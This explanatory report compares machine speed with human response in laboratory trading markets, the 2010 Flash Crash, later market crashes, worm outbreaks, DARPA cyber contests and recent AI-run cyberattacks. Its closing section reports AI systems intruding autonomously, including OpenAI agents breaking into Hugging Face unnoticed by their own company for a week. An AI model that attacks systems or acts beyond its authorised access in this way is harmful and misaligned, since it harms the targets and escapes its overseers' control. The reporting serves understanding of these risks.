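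Cartlidge and Cliff present the result as tentative evidence of a boundary between 0.1 and 1 second, but they describe the response as gradual rather than sudden. The largest increase, six percentage points, came between the 10-second and five-second robots, although people can react faster than either. The settings also exaggerate the differences in speed. Each trade woke the sleeping robots, and there should have been a trade about every four seconds, so a "10-second" robot often acted well before 10 seconds had passed. The same six students took part in six markets in a row, so the 23 results are not fully independent.

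In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2025) found stronger separation with slower robots. They recruited 746 students in Wuhan and used a different trading program, which acted about once a second or once every five seconds. Some of their markets had three people and three robots on each side. The table compares these balanced markets with the Bristol markets.

| Experiment | Robots act about every | Trades between like and like | Market efficiency |
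|---|---|---|---|
| Cartlidge and Cliff | 0.1 seconds | 58.5% | 98.4% |
| Cartlidge and Cliff | 1 second | 54.2% | 98.4% |
| Cartlidge and Cliff | 5 seconds | 53.5% | 98.1% |
| Cartlidge and Cliff | 10 seconds | 47.5% | 98.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1 second | 64.3% | 98.9% |
| Peng and colleagues | 5 seconds | 51.6% | 98.4% |

One-second robots separated from people clearly in Wuhan but not in Bristol, so the boundary depends on the market as well as on human reactions. Simple reaction time is a poor guide here because participants also had to read the offers, choose a price and enter an order. De Luca (2015), in *Why Robots Failed*, timed traders in 24 similar markets in Madrid. People took a median of 10 to 20 seconds to complete a profitable assignment, including any wait for someone to accept their offer. Robots took 0.1 to 1.7 seconds, so even a robot that acts once a second is much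 faster than a student at this task.

The timing of assignments probably explains much of the separation. In Bristol, a human buyer, a human seller and their robot counterparts all received assignments at the same moment. Two fast robots could trade before either person had read the screen, which left the two people to trade with each other. In Wuhan, traders knew all their assignments at the start of each period, and in a typical market with fast robots nearly all the first trades were between robots. Quick and slow people would presumably separate in the same way, so separation doesn't require programs to behave differently at high speed.

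### Separation without crashes

Separation did not push prices away from equilibrium in Bristol. Cartlidge and Cliff measured the distance as

α = (100 / P₀) × √(Σ(pᵢ − P₀)² / n),

where P₀ is the equilibrium price and pᵢ is the price of each of the n trades. If P₀ is 200 and every trade takes place at either 198 or 202, α is 1%. At every robot speed, α fell from almost 10% in the first 72 seconds to about 2% in the next 72, and to about 1% by the end. Efficiency also stayed high in both Bristol and Wuhan, whether or not people and robots separated.

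The Bristol experiment therefore supports one part of Johnson's account, that people trade less with machines when the machines are faster, but it did not reproduce the extreme events. Cartlidge and Cliff point out that their market was too constrained to produce any, because buyers could not sell, sellers could not buy and nobody could trade at a loss. A robot could not sell as the price fell and buy back at a lower price, so there was little to drive a fall further. For the same reason, the absence of crashes is not evidence against Johnson's group.

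### Do faster robots make markets less efficient?

Johnson and colleagues cited the Bristol work in their published paper as additional support. They wrote that the laboratory market was efficient when machines acted at human speeds and inefficient when machines acted faster, and they likened the inefficient phase to a market with many extreme price changes (quoted in Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018, *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*). But the 2012 markets showed no such difference in efficiency. The difference had appeared only in an earlier set of Bristol experiments, whose robots had a fault.

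Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues (2012), in *Too Fast Too Furious*, ran seven 20-minute markets in 2011, three with robots that acted every 0.1 seconds and four with robots that acted every 10 seconds. Market efficiency was 93.6% with the fast robots and 96.0% with the slow ones. People's own efficiency was 90.6% against fast robots and 96.3% against slow ones, while the robots did about equally well at both speeds. The researchers suggested that the fast robots' offers either confused people or came and went too quickly for people to take them into account.

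The fault was in a rule that made a robot accept the best available offer once the spread was small enough. The software set this threshold at 15% of the price instead of the intended 1%. With a best bid of 186 and a best offer of 214, for example, the spread is 14%, so a robot buyer with a limit of at least 214 would have paid 214 at once instead of bidding 187 and waiting. By the 2012 experiments the Bristol team had corrected the threshold, and efficiency no longer depended on speed.

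The fault cannot be the whole explanation, because the slow robots had it too and people did well against them. In their 2018 review, Cartlidge and Cliff suggest that fast robots traded mainly with one another, so money lost by one robot went to another, while people suffered from the distorted prices. They also describe a 2016 pilot study in Ningbo in which robots could place loss-making orders. Prices settled at equilibrium when the robots acted every 10 seconds but not when they acted every 0.1 seconds. People may have corrected the robots' mistakes when they had time to, which would fit the theory of delayed feedback. However, the evidence comes from seven markets and a pilot study, and the 2011 and 2012 experiments also differed in their participants, assignments and length.

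De Luca found that the design of the robots could matter more than their speed. With the 15% threshold, robots that could keep only one order open at a time completed profitable assignments in a median of 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for people. People still earned more, by 18.4% of the two groups' average profit. When De Luca let the robots keep several orders open at once, as people could, the gap shrank to 1.8% and the two groups' efficiency no longer differed significantly. With the threshold at 1%, robots did better than people whether they could keep one order open or several.

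These markets also complicate the explanation of the fault. When robots were limited to one order, prices were closer to equilibrium with the 15% threshold (α of 6.4%) than with the 1% threshold (α of 17.3%). When robots could have several orders, prices were closer to equilibrium with the 1% threshold.

The timing of assignments also affects the outcome. IBM researchers reported in 2001 that robots consistently beat people in markets with separate trading periods. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (2011), another Foresight review, found that people did better than robots when assignments arrived gradually, and concluded that the robots' earlier advantage might have come from the artificial design of the earlier experiments. The 15% threshold may also have helped people do better, because one of the two robot types in the new experiments had it.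 In the 2012 markets, the fastest robots were significantly more efficient than slower ones only when assignments arrived in a fixed, repeating order. Cartlidge and Cliff regard this as an artefact, because real orders do not arrive in repeating cycles.

### When all the robots are on one side

In other Wuhan markets, where robots made up all the sellers or all the buyers, fast robots did very badly. The table gives the sellers' share of the possible profit against six human buyers, with the average price in brackets. The competitive equilibrium price was 260.

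| Number of sellers | Human sellers | Five-second robots | One-second robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 48.7% (259) | 43.5% (253) | 14.3% (223) |
| Two | 61.2% (273) | 62.3% (274) | 25.0% (233) |
| One | 76.2% (297) | 86.0% (306) | 33.3% (242) |

Peng and colleagues attribute this to robots that concede too quickly. A fast robot that has not sold anything soon lowers its price, then lowers it again, so buyers do best by waiting. The same happened in reverse when the robots were buyers. Six fast robot buyers paid an average of 293 and kept 17.5% of the possible profit, compared with 50.2% for six human buyers.

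Six copies of one program on the same side of a market resemble the crowds in Johnson's model, and they pushed the average price 14% below equilibrium. But a single fast seller also sold too cheaply, with no other seller to crowd with. The low prices differed from crashes because they lasted for minutes and the people who could have corrected them were profiting from them. Buyers could not resell what they bought, so nobody could make money by pushing the price back up. Efficiency with six fast sellers was still 98.1%, so the buyers gained nearly all of what the robots lost.

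The fast and slow robots differed in information as well as speed. Following IBM's design, Peng and colleagues let the fast robots adjust their prices after offers that nobody accepted, but the slow robots did not use this information. The slow robots may therefore have held out for better prices partly because they had less information. An experiment that gave both kinds the same information would show how much of the loss comes from speed.

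### When people choose the robots

The researchers controlled the robots in the Bristol and Wuhan experiments, but in *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) let participants launch their own. In 17 sessions at two universities in Melbourne, 137 students traded a share that paid a random dividend, averaging 50 cents, after each of 15 periods and then became worthless. The share was therefore worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after each period. People in such markets often pay far more than the share is worth, until the price collapses near the end. Participants could both buy and sell, so crashes were possible.

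In 13 of the sessions, participants could use robots as well as trade by hand. One type of robot kept an offer in the order book at a price its owner chose. The other type waited until someone else's offer reached a chosen price, then immediately tried to accept it. Participants could stop and replace their robots freely in seven sessions but could not stop them during a period in the other six. In three of those six, they also paid a penalty if they did not launch a robot in time.

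Robots did not make prices more accurate. Spreads were wider than in the manual sessions for the first ten periods, and sudden price jumps were more common early on. In the first session with robots, participants launched 35 robots in the opening period, but only about five were active at any moment because people kept stopping and replacing them. The price swung widely during that period. Launches later settled at 10 to 15 per period. Asparouhova and colleagues attribute the early swings to poor coordination among participants who did not yet know how others would trade.

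The Melbourne experiment did not vary the robots' speed, so it cannot show whether speed caused the jumps. It also defined a flash crash or surge loosely, as any price change more than two standard deviations from the session's average, however long it took. If price changes followed a normal distribution, about one in 20 would qualify. In a regression that allowed for differences between periods, only the sessions with compulsory robots had significantly more of these events than manual trading. Those sessions also had about a third more trades per period, so there were more chances for an event to occur.

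Trading by hand may have made sudden price falls less likely. The odds of a sudden fall were about 65% lower for trades that involved a manual order. There was no such difference for sudden rises overall, but rises were more likely when a small manual order triggered the trade. However, participants chose when to trade by hand and may have done so mostly when the price was steady, so the correlation does not prove that manual trading prevented any falls.

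### How well the laboratory represents a real market

All of these experiments used students in small markets. Professional traders would probably respond faster, and would have software to help them. The robots were also far slower than those in real markets. The quickest acted every 0.1 seconds, an interval at least 10,000 times as long as a typical race on the London Stock Exchange.

That difference matters less if the effect depends on how much faster machines are than people. Students in Madrid took 10 to 20 seconds to complete a profitable assignment, which is 100 to 200 times the 0.1 seconds between the fastest robots' actions. On this rough comparison, the speed gap in the laboratory is fairly close to the 500-fold gap between a person who takes one second and a program that takes two milliseconds.

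Language models might allow researchers to run larger markets cheaply if they behave enough like people. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) examines whether they do by comparing models with people in laboratory markets, while *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) answers no in its title. *Machine Spirits* (2026) looks at how such models speculate. To replace people in an experiment on speed, a model would need to match their delays as well as their choices.

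The structure of the laboratory markets is a more serious limit. Each had a single order book, so no trader could sweep one exchange while better offers remained on another. The Bristol and Wuhan traders only filled assignments, so there were no market makers to withdraw. These experiments can show how people and machines come to trade separately, but they leave out several conditions that appear to produce subsecond crashes in real markets.

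## How does a subsecond process become a crash that people can see?

A price move that lasts less than a second can grow into a crash if it makes further moves more likely. Each sale may use up offers to buy, lead market makers to cancel other offers, or trigger another automatic sale. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell for several minutes before recovering.

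### The Flash Crash by the clock

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled markets that day. Gregg Berman of the SEC, one of the two US regulators that investigated the crash, said in a speech that the E-mini's order book held offers to buy about 100,000 contracts in the morning but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon (Berman, 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*).

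At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' description of the selling program, which was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency firms, slower investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs also sold the equivalent shares, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

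By 2:40 the order book held offers for only 15,000 contracts. The 16 most active high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, so they could not absorb the sale, and they soon began to sell what they had bought. They did much of their trading with one another, which regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

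At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, and the price had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard on the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. It acts when a series of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, would move the price by more than six index points, or roughly 0.6%. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could be filled until the exchange set a new price by auction. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price soon began to rise.

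Many shares were still falling. According to a timeline by CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15 and the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. The New York Stock Exchange had already halted automatic trading in both, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Some were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids that market makers posted without intending to trade. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. The E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price by 3:08.

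### Why the fall took minutes

The E-mini's price moves in steps of about 0.025%, so a 5% fall over three and a half minutes is about 200 steps, or an average of about one a second. A program can trade or cancel an offer in a few milliseconds, but the next trade or cancellation may have to wait for something slower, such as a sale that depends on the previous minute's volume.

Some links between markets were very fast. Lash, a Reuters reporter, described a sequence that Nanex found in its price records. At 2:42 someone sold $125 million of E-mini contracts. Traders sold more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, 25 milliseconds later, too soon for a person to have responded.

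The mutual fund's program also contained a feedback loop. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that the program sold faster when volume rose, even though buyers had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. Trading was already heavy that afternoon, and the program's own sales added to the volume. It finished in 19 minutes. At the previous three days' average volume of about 5,900 contracts a minute, it would have sold about 530 a minute and taken two hours and 20 minutes.

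Suppose each contract the program sells produces c contracts of trading in the following minute, counting the sale itself, as firms pass it on. If B is the volume from everyone else's trading, total volume settles at

B / (1 − 0.09c).

With c = 5, volume is 1.8 times B, and with c = 10 it is ten times B. If c is above about 11, volume and selling keep growing until the program finishes. These values of c are only illustrations, but they show how a rule that looks cautious, selling at 9% of volume, can speed up its own selling.

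The disappearance of offers to buy probably mattered more than the speed of selling. The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, when the price was mostly rising, so it sold faster during the recovery than during the crash. The difference was the number of willing buyers. An order to sell 1,000 contracts would have used up 1% of the buy orders available that morning, 7% of those at 2:40 and nearly all of those at 2:45:28.

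### What high-frequency firms contributed

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the same study, concluded that high-frequency firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The regulators reached a similar view. Berman reported that 17 such firms accounted for 40 to 50% of the dollar volume in the stock market and became net sellers as prices dropped, so they "did ride that wave down". The two conclusions are not fully independent, because the regulators' account of the futures market drew on a preliminary version of Kirilenko's study.

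The published version claims more specifically that high-frequency firms traded during the fall much as they had on the previous three days, when nothing unusual happened. On those days they tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell in the same second as it fell. They were also good at taking the last offers before a price change. They normally made 34% of the purchases that accepted someone else's best offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before that offer moved up.

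This behaviour does little harm when the order book is full. Shortly before the pause, the firms quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. That was far fewer than the mutual fund's 35,000, but nearly twice the buying interest left at 2:45:28. The same rules can therefore have a much larger effect once other buyers have gone, so a crash does not require programs to switch to a new kind of behaviour at high speed, as the idea of a separate machine regime might suggest.

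Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reached a related result by simulation in *The Flash Crash*, a draft with the same main title as Kirilenko's study. The risk of a crash depended on the ratio of high-frequency traders who take liquidity to slower traders who trade on what they think shares are worth. In their account, the market becomes fragile when the slower traders leave.

They also doubted the US government's claim that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had helped cause the crash with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. His orders were far from the current price, and such orders had almost no relationship with later price movements. But the researchers could not rule out that some programs had reacted to his orders.

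In *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen presented suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving a large seller to rely on the buyers in a single market. The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge reports that the first shares whose prices diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. Arbitrage could have spread the fall at first and then deepened it by stopping, since buyers in other markets no longer absorbed some of the selling.

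### The dispute over delayed prices

Nanex called late price data one of the prime causes. It found that some New York Stock Exchange quotes reached the public feed more than 30 seconds late, while customers who paid for the exchange's direct feed saw current ones. Varma's *Time stamping by stock exchanges* quotes Nanex's finding that from 2:42:46 the exchange's bids appeared higher than the best offers to sell elsewhere, in about 100 stocks at first and over 250 within two minutes. In a falling market, an outdated bid looks high, so a program might send a sell order to the exchange for a bid that no longer exists.

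The regulators confirmed the delays but found no evidence that they started the crash. According to Berman, most firms that supplied liquidity used direct feeds. The timing also counts against Nanex's explanation, since most of the buying interest in the E-mini had gone by 2:40, before the delays that Nanex found. Late quotes could still have made the fall in shares worse, because firms that saw conflicting prices had good reason to stop trading.

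Nanex also objected that the mutual fund's trades did not occur near the "ignition point", according to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. Berman accepted that individual sales did not line up with every price move, but argued that the fund's order changed how other traders behaved over several minutes. His explanation is plausible, but harder to check than a claim that one trade moved the price.

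What ended the crash is also uncertain. CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause, which gave traders time to put new orders in the book. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been arriving later and later since the crash began. At almost the same moment as the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The two changes came only seconds apart, so one crash is not enough evidence to tell which mattered, and the pause may have been necessary for the data to catch up.

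### Time to act but not to understand

The crash as a whole was slow enough for people to act. In the minute before its low, Procter & Gamble went from a 23% loss to a 36% loss. Berman calculated that $25 million would have been enough to buy everything sold in that minute at the earlier price. The stock rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes, so anyone who had bought would have made a large profit.

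Traders held back because they did not know whether the prices were real. They told SEC staff that they had hit limits on losses and risk, and that they suspected faults in their data. Trading on wrong data was unsafe, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right. Withdrawing was sensible for each firm, but it removed the buyers that the market needed.

After the crash, the SEC needed about three months to assemble the order data for shares, while teams of 20 or more people conducted interviews. Even then, its staff mostly studied trading minute by minute, because exchange records were too inconsistent to line up by the millisecond. The five-second pause was long enough for a person to send a prepared order, but not to find the cause of the crash. Programs could equally have supplied the new offers.

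### A typing error in 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader's mistake started a similar fall in Europe. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the FCA fined a London subsidiary of the bank Citigroup, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed that value into the field for the number of units. This created an order for $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

A single window displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order, and at 8:56 a.m. the rest went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day. Further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the program ran. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 9:10.

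An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Fortune (2022) put the temporary loss of market value at €300 billion ($315 billion), about 225 times the value of the shares sold. The loss can be this much larger than the sales even if nobody else sells, because market value applies the latest price to every share in existence. But the ratio does imply that there were few bids near the current price, perhaps because of a public holiday in the UK.

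The main obstacle here was connecting the fall with its cause, not speed. The order ran for 14 minutes, and cancelling it took one person. While its own program was selling, the firm was making internal enquiries and checking newswires to find out why prices had moved. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK's banking regulator, another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

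### Forced sales in October 2025

President Trump's announcement of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods triggered the crypto-asset crash of 10 October 2025. The sales came from rules that exchanges apply to borrowed money, under which they forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions within roughly a day. Bitcoin lost more than 10%, and many smaller crypto-assets lost far more.

A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%. The exchange's software therefore sells the position slightly before that point, without asking its owner. The sale pushes the price down and may bring other positions to their limits. If each 1% fall forces sales that lower the price by a further r%, an initial fall of D% grows to

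D / (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. Suppose a 1% fall forces $200 million of sales, and it takes $400 million of sales to lower the price by 1%. Then r is 0.5, and a 5% fall on bad news becomes 10%. If market makers withdraw half their bids, $200 million is enough to lower the price by 1%. At that point r reaches 1, and the fall continues until new buyers arrive or there are no more positions to close.

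When forced sales do not cover the losses, exchanges can also close profitable positions on the other side, a procedure called automatic deleveraging. A trader who had offset a bet on one crypto-asset with a bet against another could have the second bet closed and be left exposed to the fall.

Nobody could intervene between a position reaching its limit and the exchange selling it. Owners could act earlier by adding money or reducing their positions, and the crash lasted long enough for some to do so. Unlike traders in 2010, they also knew what had set off the crash. But they could not see how many other positions were close to their limits, so they could not tell how much further the forced sales would go.

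## Has cyber conflict already outrun human response?

Some computer attacks have been too fast for people to stop since at least January 2003, when a worm called Slammer infected most of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and each infected machine then infects others. Most other attacks take hours or days, though, and organisations often need weeks to repair the flaws involved.

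### How fast worms spread

Slammer began spreading shortly before 5:30 a.m. UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true total was higher, because a programming mistake kept many copies of the worm from contacting the networks the researchers were monitoring. The paper estimates that the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

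At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, as the same researchers reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Starting from one machine, the number after t seconds would be

2^(t / 8.5).

If the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, one infected machine would lead to 65,536 after sixteen doublings, or 136 seconds. The real outbreak took longer because the doubling slowed down. The San Diego Supercomputer Center gives the 8.5-second figure for the first minute. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together trying to reach new ones more than 55 million times a second, and many networks had no capacity left.

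Early in the outbreak, each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second on average. At that rate, roughly 14,000 machines could have made all 55 million attempts a second. The other infected machines, more than four fifths of the eventual total, added little because they were competing for the same connections.

The early growth is close to what random searching would produce. Slammer picked addresses at random from about 4.3 billion (2³²) possibilities. If each infected machine tries s addresses a second and V machines are vulnerable, the infection grows at a rate of

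a = s × V / 2³².

With s at 4,000 and V at 75,000, a is 0.07 per second and the number of infected machines doubles every 9.9 seconds. Doubling in 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which fits the researchers' view that they had missed some.

The Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001. The number of infected machines doubled in 37 minutes. If that rate had stayed constant, the worm would have needed over 11 hours to spread from one machine to 359,000. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each machine it contacted, so latency limited its speed. Slammer sent copies without waiting, so only the capacity of the connection limited its speed.

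The rule for late corrections to a runaway price also applies to defenders who clean up infected machines. They can contain an outbreak only if a × d is less than 1, where a is its growth rate per second and d is their delay in seconds. Slammer's measured growth rate was about 0.08 per second, so defenders would have had to respond within about 12 seconds. For Code Red the limit was about 53 minutes, which a well-organised team might have met.

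Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered a quick response. The blocking relieved the networks, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not limit the spread of such worms and that defences had to be automatic. They also warned that if Slammer had stopped searching after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

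People did have time to act before the outbreak. A security researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a software update, or patch, to fix it about six months before Slammer appeared. Systems with the patch installed were safe however fast the worm spread.

A worm could in theory spread much faster. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated a version of Slammer whose author already knew where every vulnerable machine was, so the worm wasted no time searching. It infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds, slightly less than the 550-millisecond average response time in Woods and colleagues' two-button test. A version that had to wait for replies took 1.3 seconds. *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006) pointed out that the half-second result depends on machines with very fast connections and ignores how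 each machine schedules the data it sends. The figure is best read as a theoretical limit, since no known worm has come close to it.

Some attacks that flood a network with traffic end before people can respond. In May 2025, one such attack sent 37.4 terabytes of data to a customer of the network company Cloudflare in 45 seconds. Cloudflare said its systems detected and blocked the flood without human intervention. Automated systems were acting on both sides, and people could contribute to the defence only by designing it in advance.

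### Machines that attack and defend

DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the best-known contest between automated attackers and defenders, the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven cyber reasoning systems competed for about ten hours. These systems find, exploit or repair security flaws without a person directing each step. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by a team in a later DARPA contest, describes the event as "machine-on-machine defense" with simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture.

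Every system received the same programs, which contained unknown flaws. It had to keep its own copies running and protected while it tried to break into its rivals' copies. The score for each program in each round was

100 × A × S × E.

A measured how well the program still worked, from 0 to 1. S was 2 if no rival had broken into it and 1 if any had. E rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the system had broken into. Installing a patch took the program offline for a whole round, which reduced that round's score to zero.

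Patching a flaw could therefore lose a system more points than leaving it unpatched. Suppose a system is not attacking anyone and its program works perfectly, but a patch would slow the program enough to reduce A to 0.9. If a rival breaks in every round, the unpatched program earns 100 points a round and the patched one earns 180, so the patch makes up for the round lost to installing it within two rounds. If nobody is attacking, the unpatched program earns 200 points a round, so patching loses 200 points immediately and another 20 in every later round.

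Systems could also inspect the patches their rivals installed, so a patch might reveal a flaw to a system that had not found it.

The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon. That same week, Mayhem entered a similar contest at the DEF CON hacker conference and finished last against 14 human teams. The contest used the same kind of simplified programs, which should have suited Mayhem. But it lasted three days, which gave people time to study the programs closely and probably made speed less important.

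DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software and let the systems use language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the scored projects, most modelled on past flaws.

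The scoring rewarded speed. A repair earned up to six points and a demonstration of a flaw up to two, but a last-minute submission earned only half as much as an immediate one. The penalty for mistakes was fairly small. A system whose submissions were right only half the time lost about 6% of its points on that project. A faulty patch on a hospital or bank network could do far more harm, so the contest may have encouraged faster and riskier repairs than a real organisation would accept.

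According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA gives the repair rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the systems found.

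The average cost was about $152 per task, not per repaired flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful demonstration, patch, assessment of a warning or bundle of related findings as a separate task. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the systems repaired. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of repairing a flaw with one system, because seven systems worked on the same flaws and also searched for real ones.

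The 2025 systems searched the same software separately rather than attacking one another, and the organisers tested each patch against the demonstrations from every team. The contest measured how quickly machines can repair software. The older, simpler 2016 contest remains the better test of how automated attackers and defenders interact.

### Intrusions run by AI

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. At its peak Claude made several requests a second, too fast for a person to check each one. But people still chose the targets and made the important decisions, perhaps four to six in each campaign.

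Reports of more independent attacks followed within a year. In April 2026, a Google vice president said that large-scale, fully automated attacks were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). The next month, Google announced that it had, for the first time, found a zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a method or program for taking advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attackers had planned to use this one widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that finding it early may have prevented that.

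By November 2026 Google's analysts believed they had found the first attack run by AI from beginning to end. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system watched for patches to widely used software. When one appeared, the system worked out which flaw it repaired, wrote an exploit and used it without human approval. The stolen data came mainly from French media, entertainment and education websites. The system was fast but left obvious traces, so defenders who look for them can detect it more easily.

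Google's claim of a "first" depends on what counts as the whole attack, because other automated attacks came earlier. In this case AI also found the flaw, whereas earlier attackers had often broken in themselves before handing over to AI. For example, Google described a campaign in September 2026 in which a suspected criminal entered an organisation's cloud systems, then set up AI agents that took thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

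In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they did in hours what would have taken a skilled person weeks. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion. OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

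Safeguards intended to hinder attackers unexpectedly delayed the investigation. Hugging Face's security team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse its logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack commands. The team then ran a model on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events.

Governments have begun to confirm such attacks too. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the first five cyberattacks in Switzerland that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure.

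The most complete public count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. In most of them, 197, a person remained in charge and AI assisted. AI worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran on its own in 25. The combined share of semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026, up to 17 November.

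The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from companies looking harder for AI or being keener to publicise it. Only 57 of the 289 entries were reported by two or more independent publishers. Even so, greater interest in AI attacks would not obviously explain such a large shift towards more autonomous ones, from 16% to 45%.

### Actions, campaigns and repairs

Security companies often say these attacks happen at machine speed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for defenders, refers to "machine-speed intrusions". The phrase suits individual actions better than whole campaigns. Even if "thousands" of credentials meant only 2,000, taking them in six hours would require one theft every 11 seconds. A person watching could not judge each theft in time, but could still stop the campaign after the first hour and save most of the credentials.

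The security company CrowdStrike defines breakout time as the time from an attacker's entry to the first move to another machine. It reported that the average for criminal groups fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case fell from 51 seconds to 27. An analyst who is already watching might respond to an average intrusion in time, but could hardly investigate and contain one in 27 seconds. These averages cover only detected intrusions and do not separate attacks run by AI from those run by people.

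Automation has mainly shortened the first step of repair, writing the patch. A cyber reasoning system can do this in under an hour, but somebody usually has to check the patch, release it and install it on every affected machine. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said that its repair system, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it.

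Installing fixes takes longer. Verizon's 2025 study of security breaches looked at flaws in the equipment that connects organisations to the internet, such as firewalls. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the repairs took a median of 32 days.

| Process | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Slammer's average time between attempts on each machine | 0.25 milliseconds |
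| Single action | Fastest move from one machine to another in 2025 | 27 seconds |
| Campaign | Flood of traffic against a Cloudflare customer | 45 seconds |
| Campaign | Slammer reaches over 90% of vulnerable machines | Under 10 minutes |
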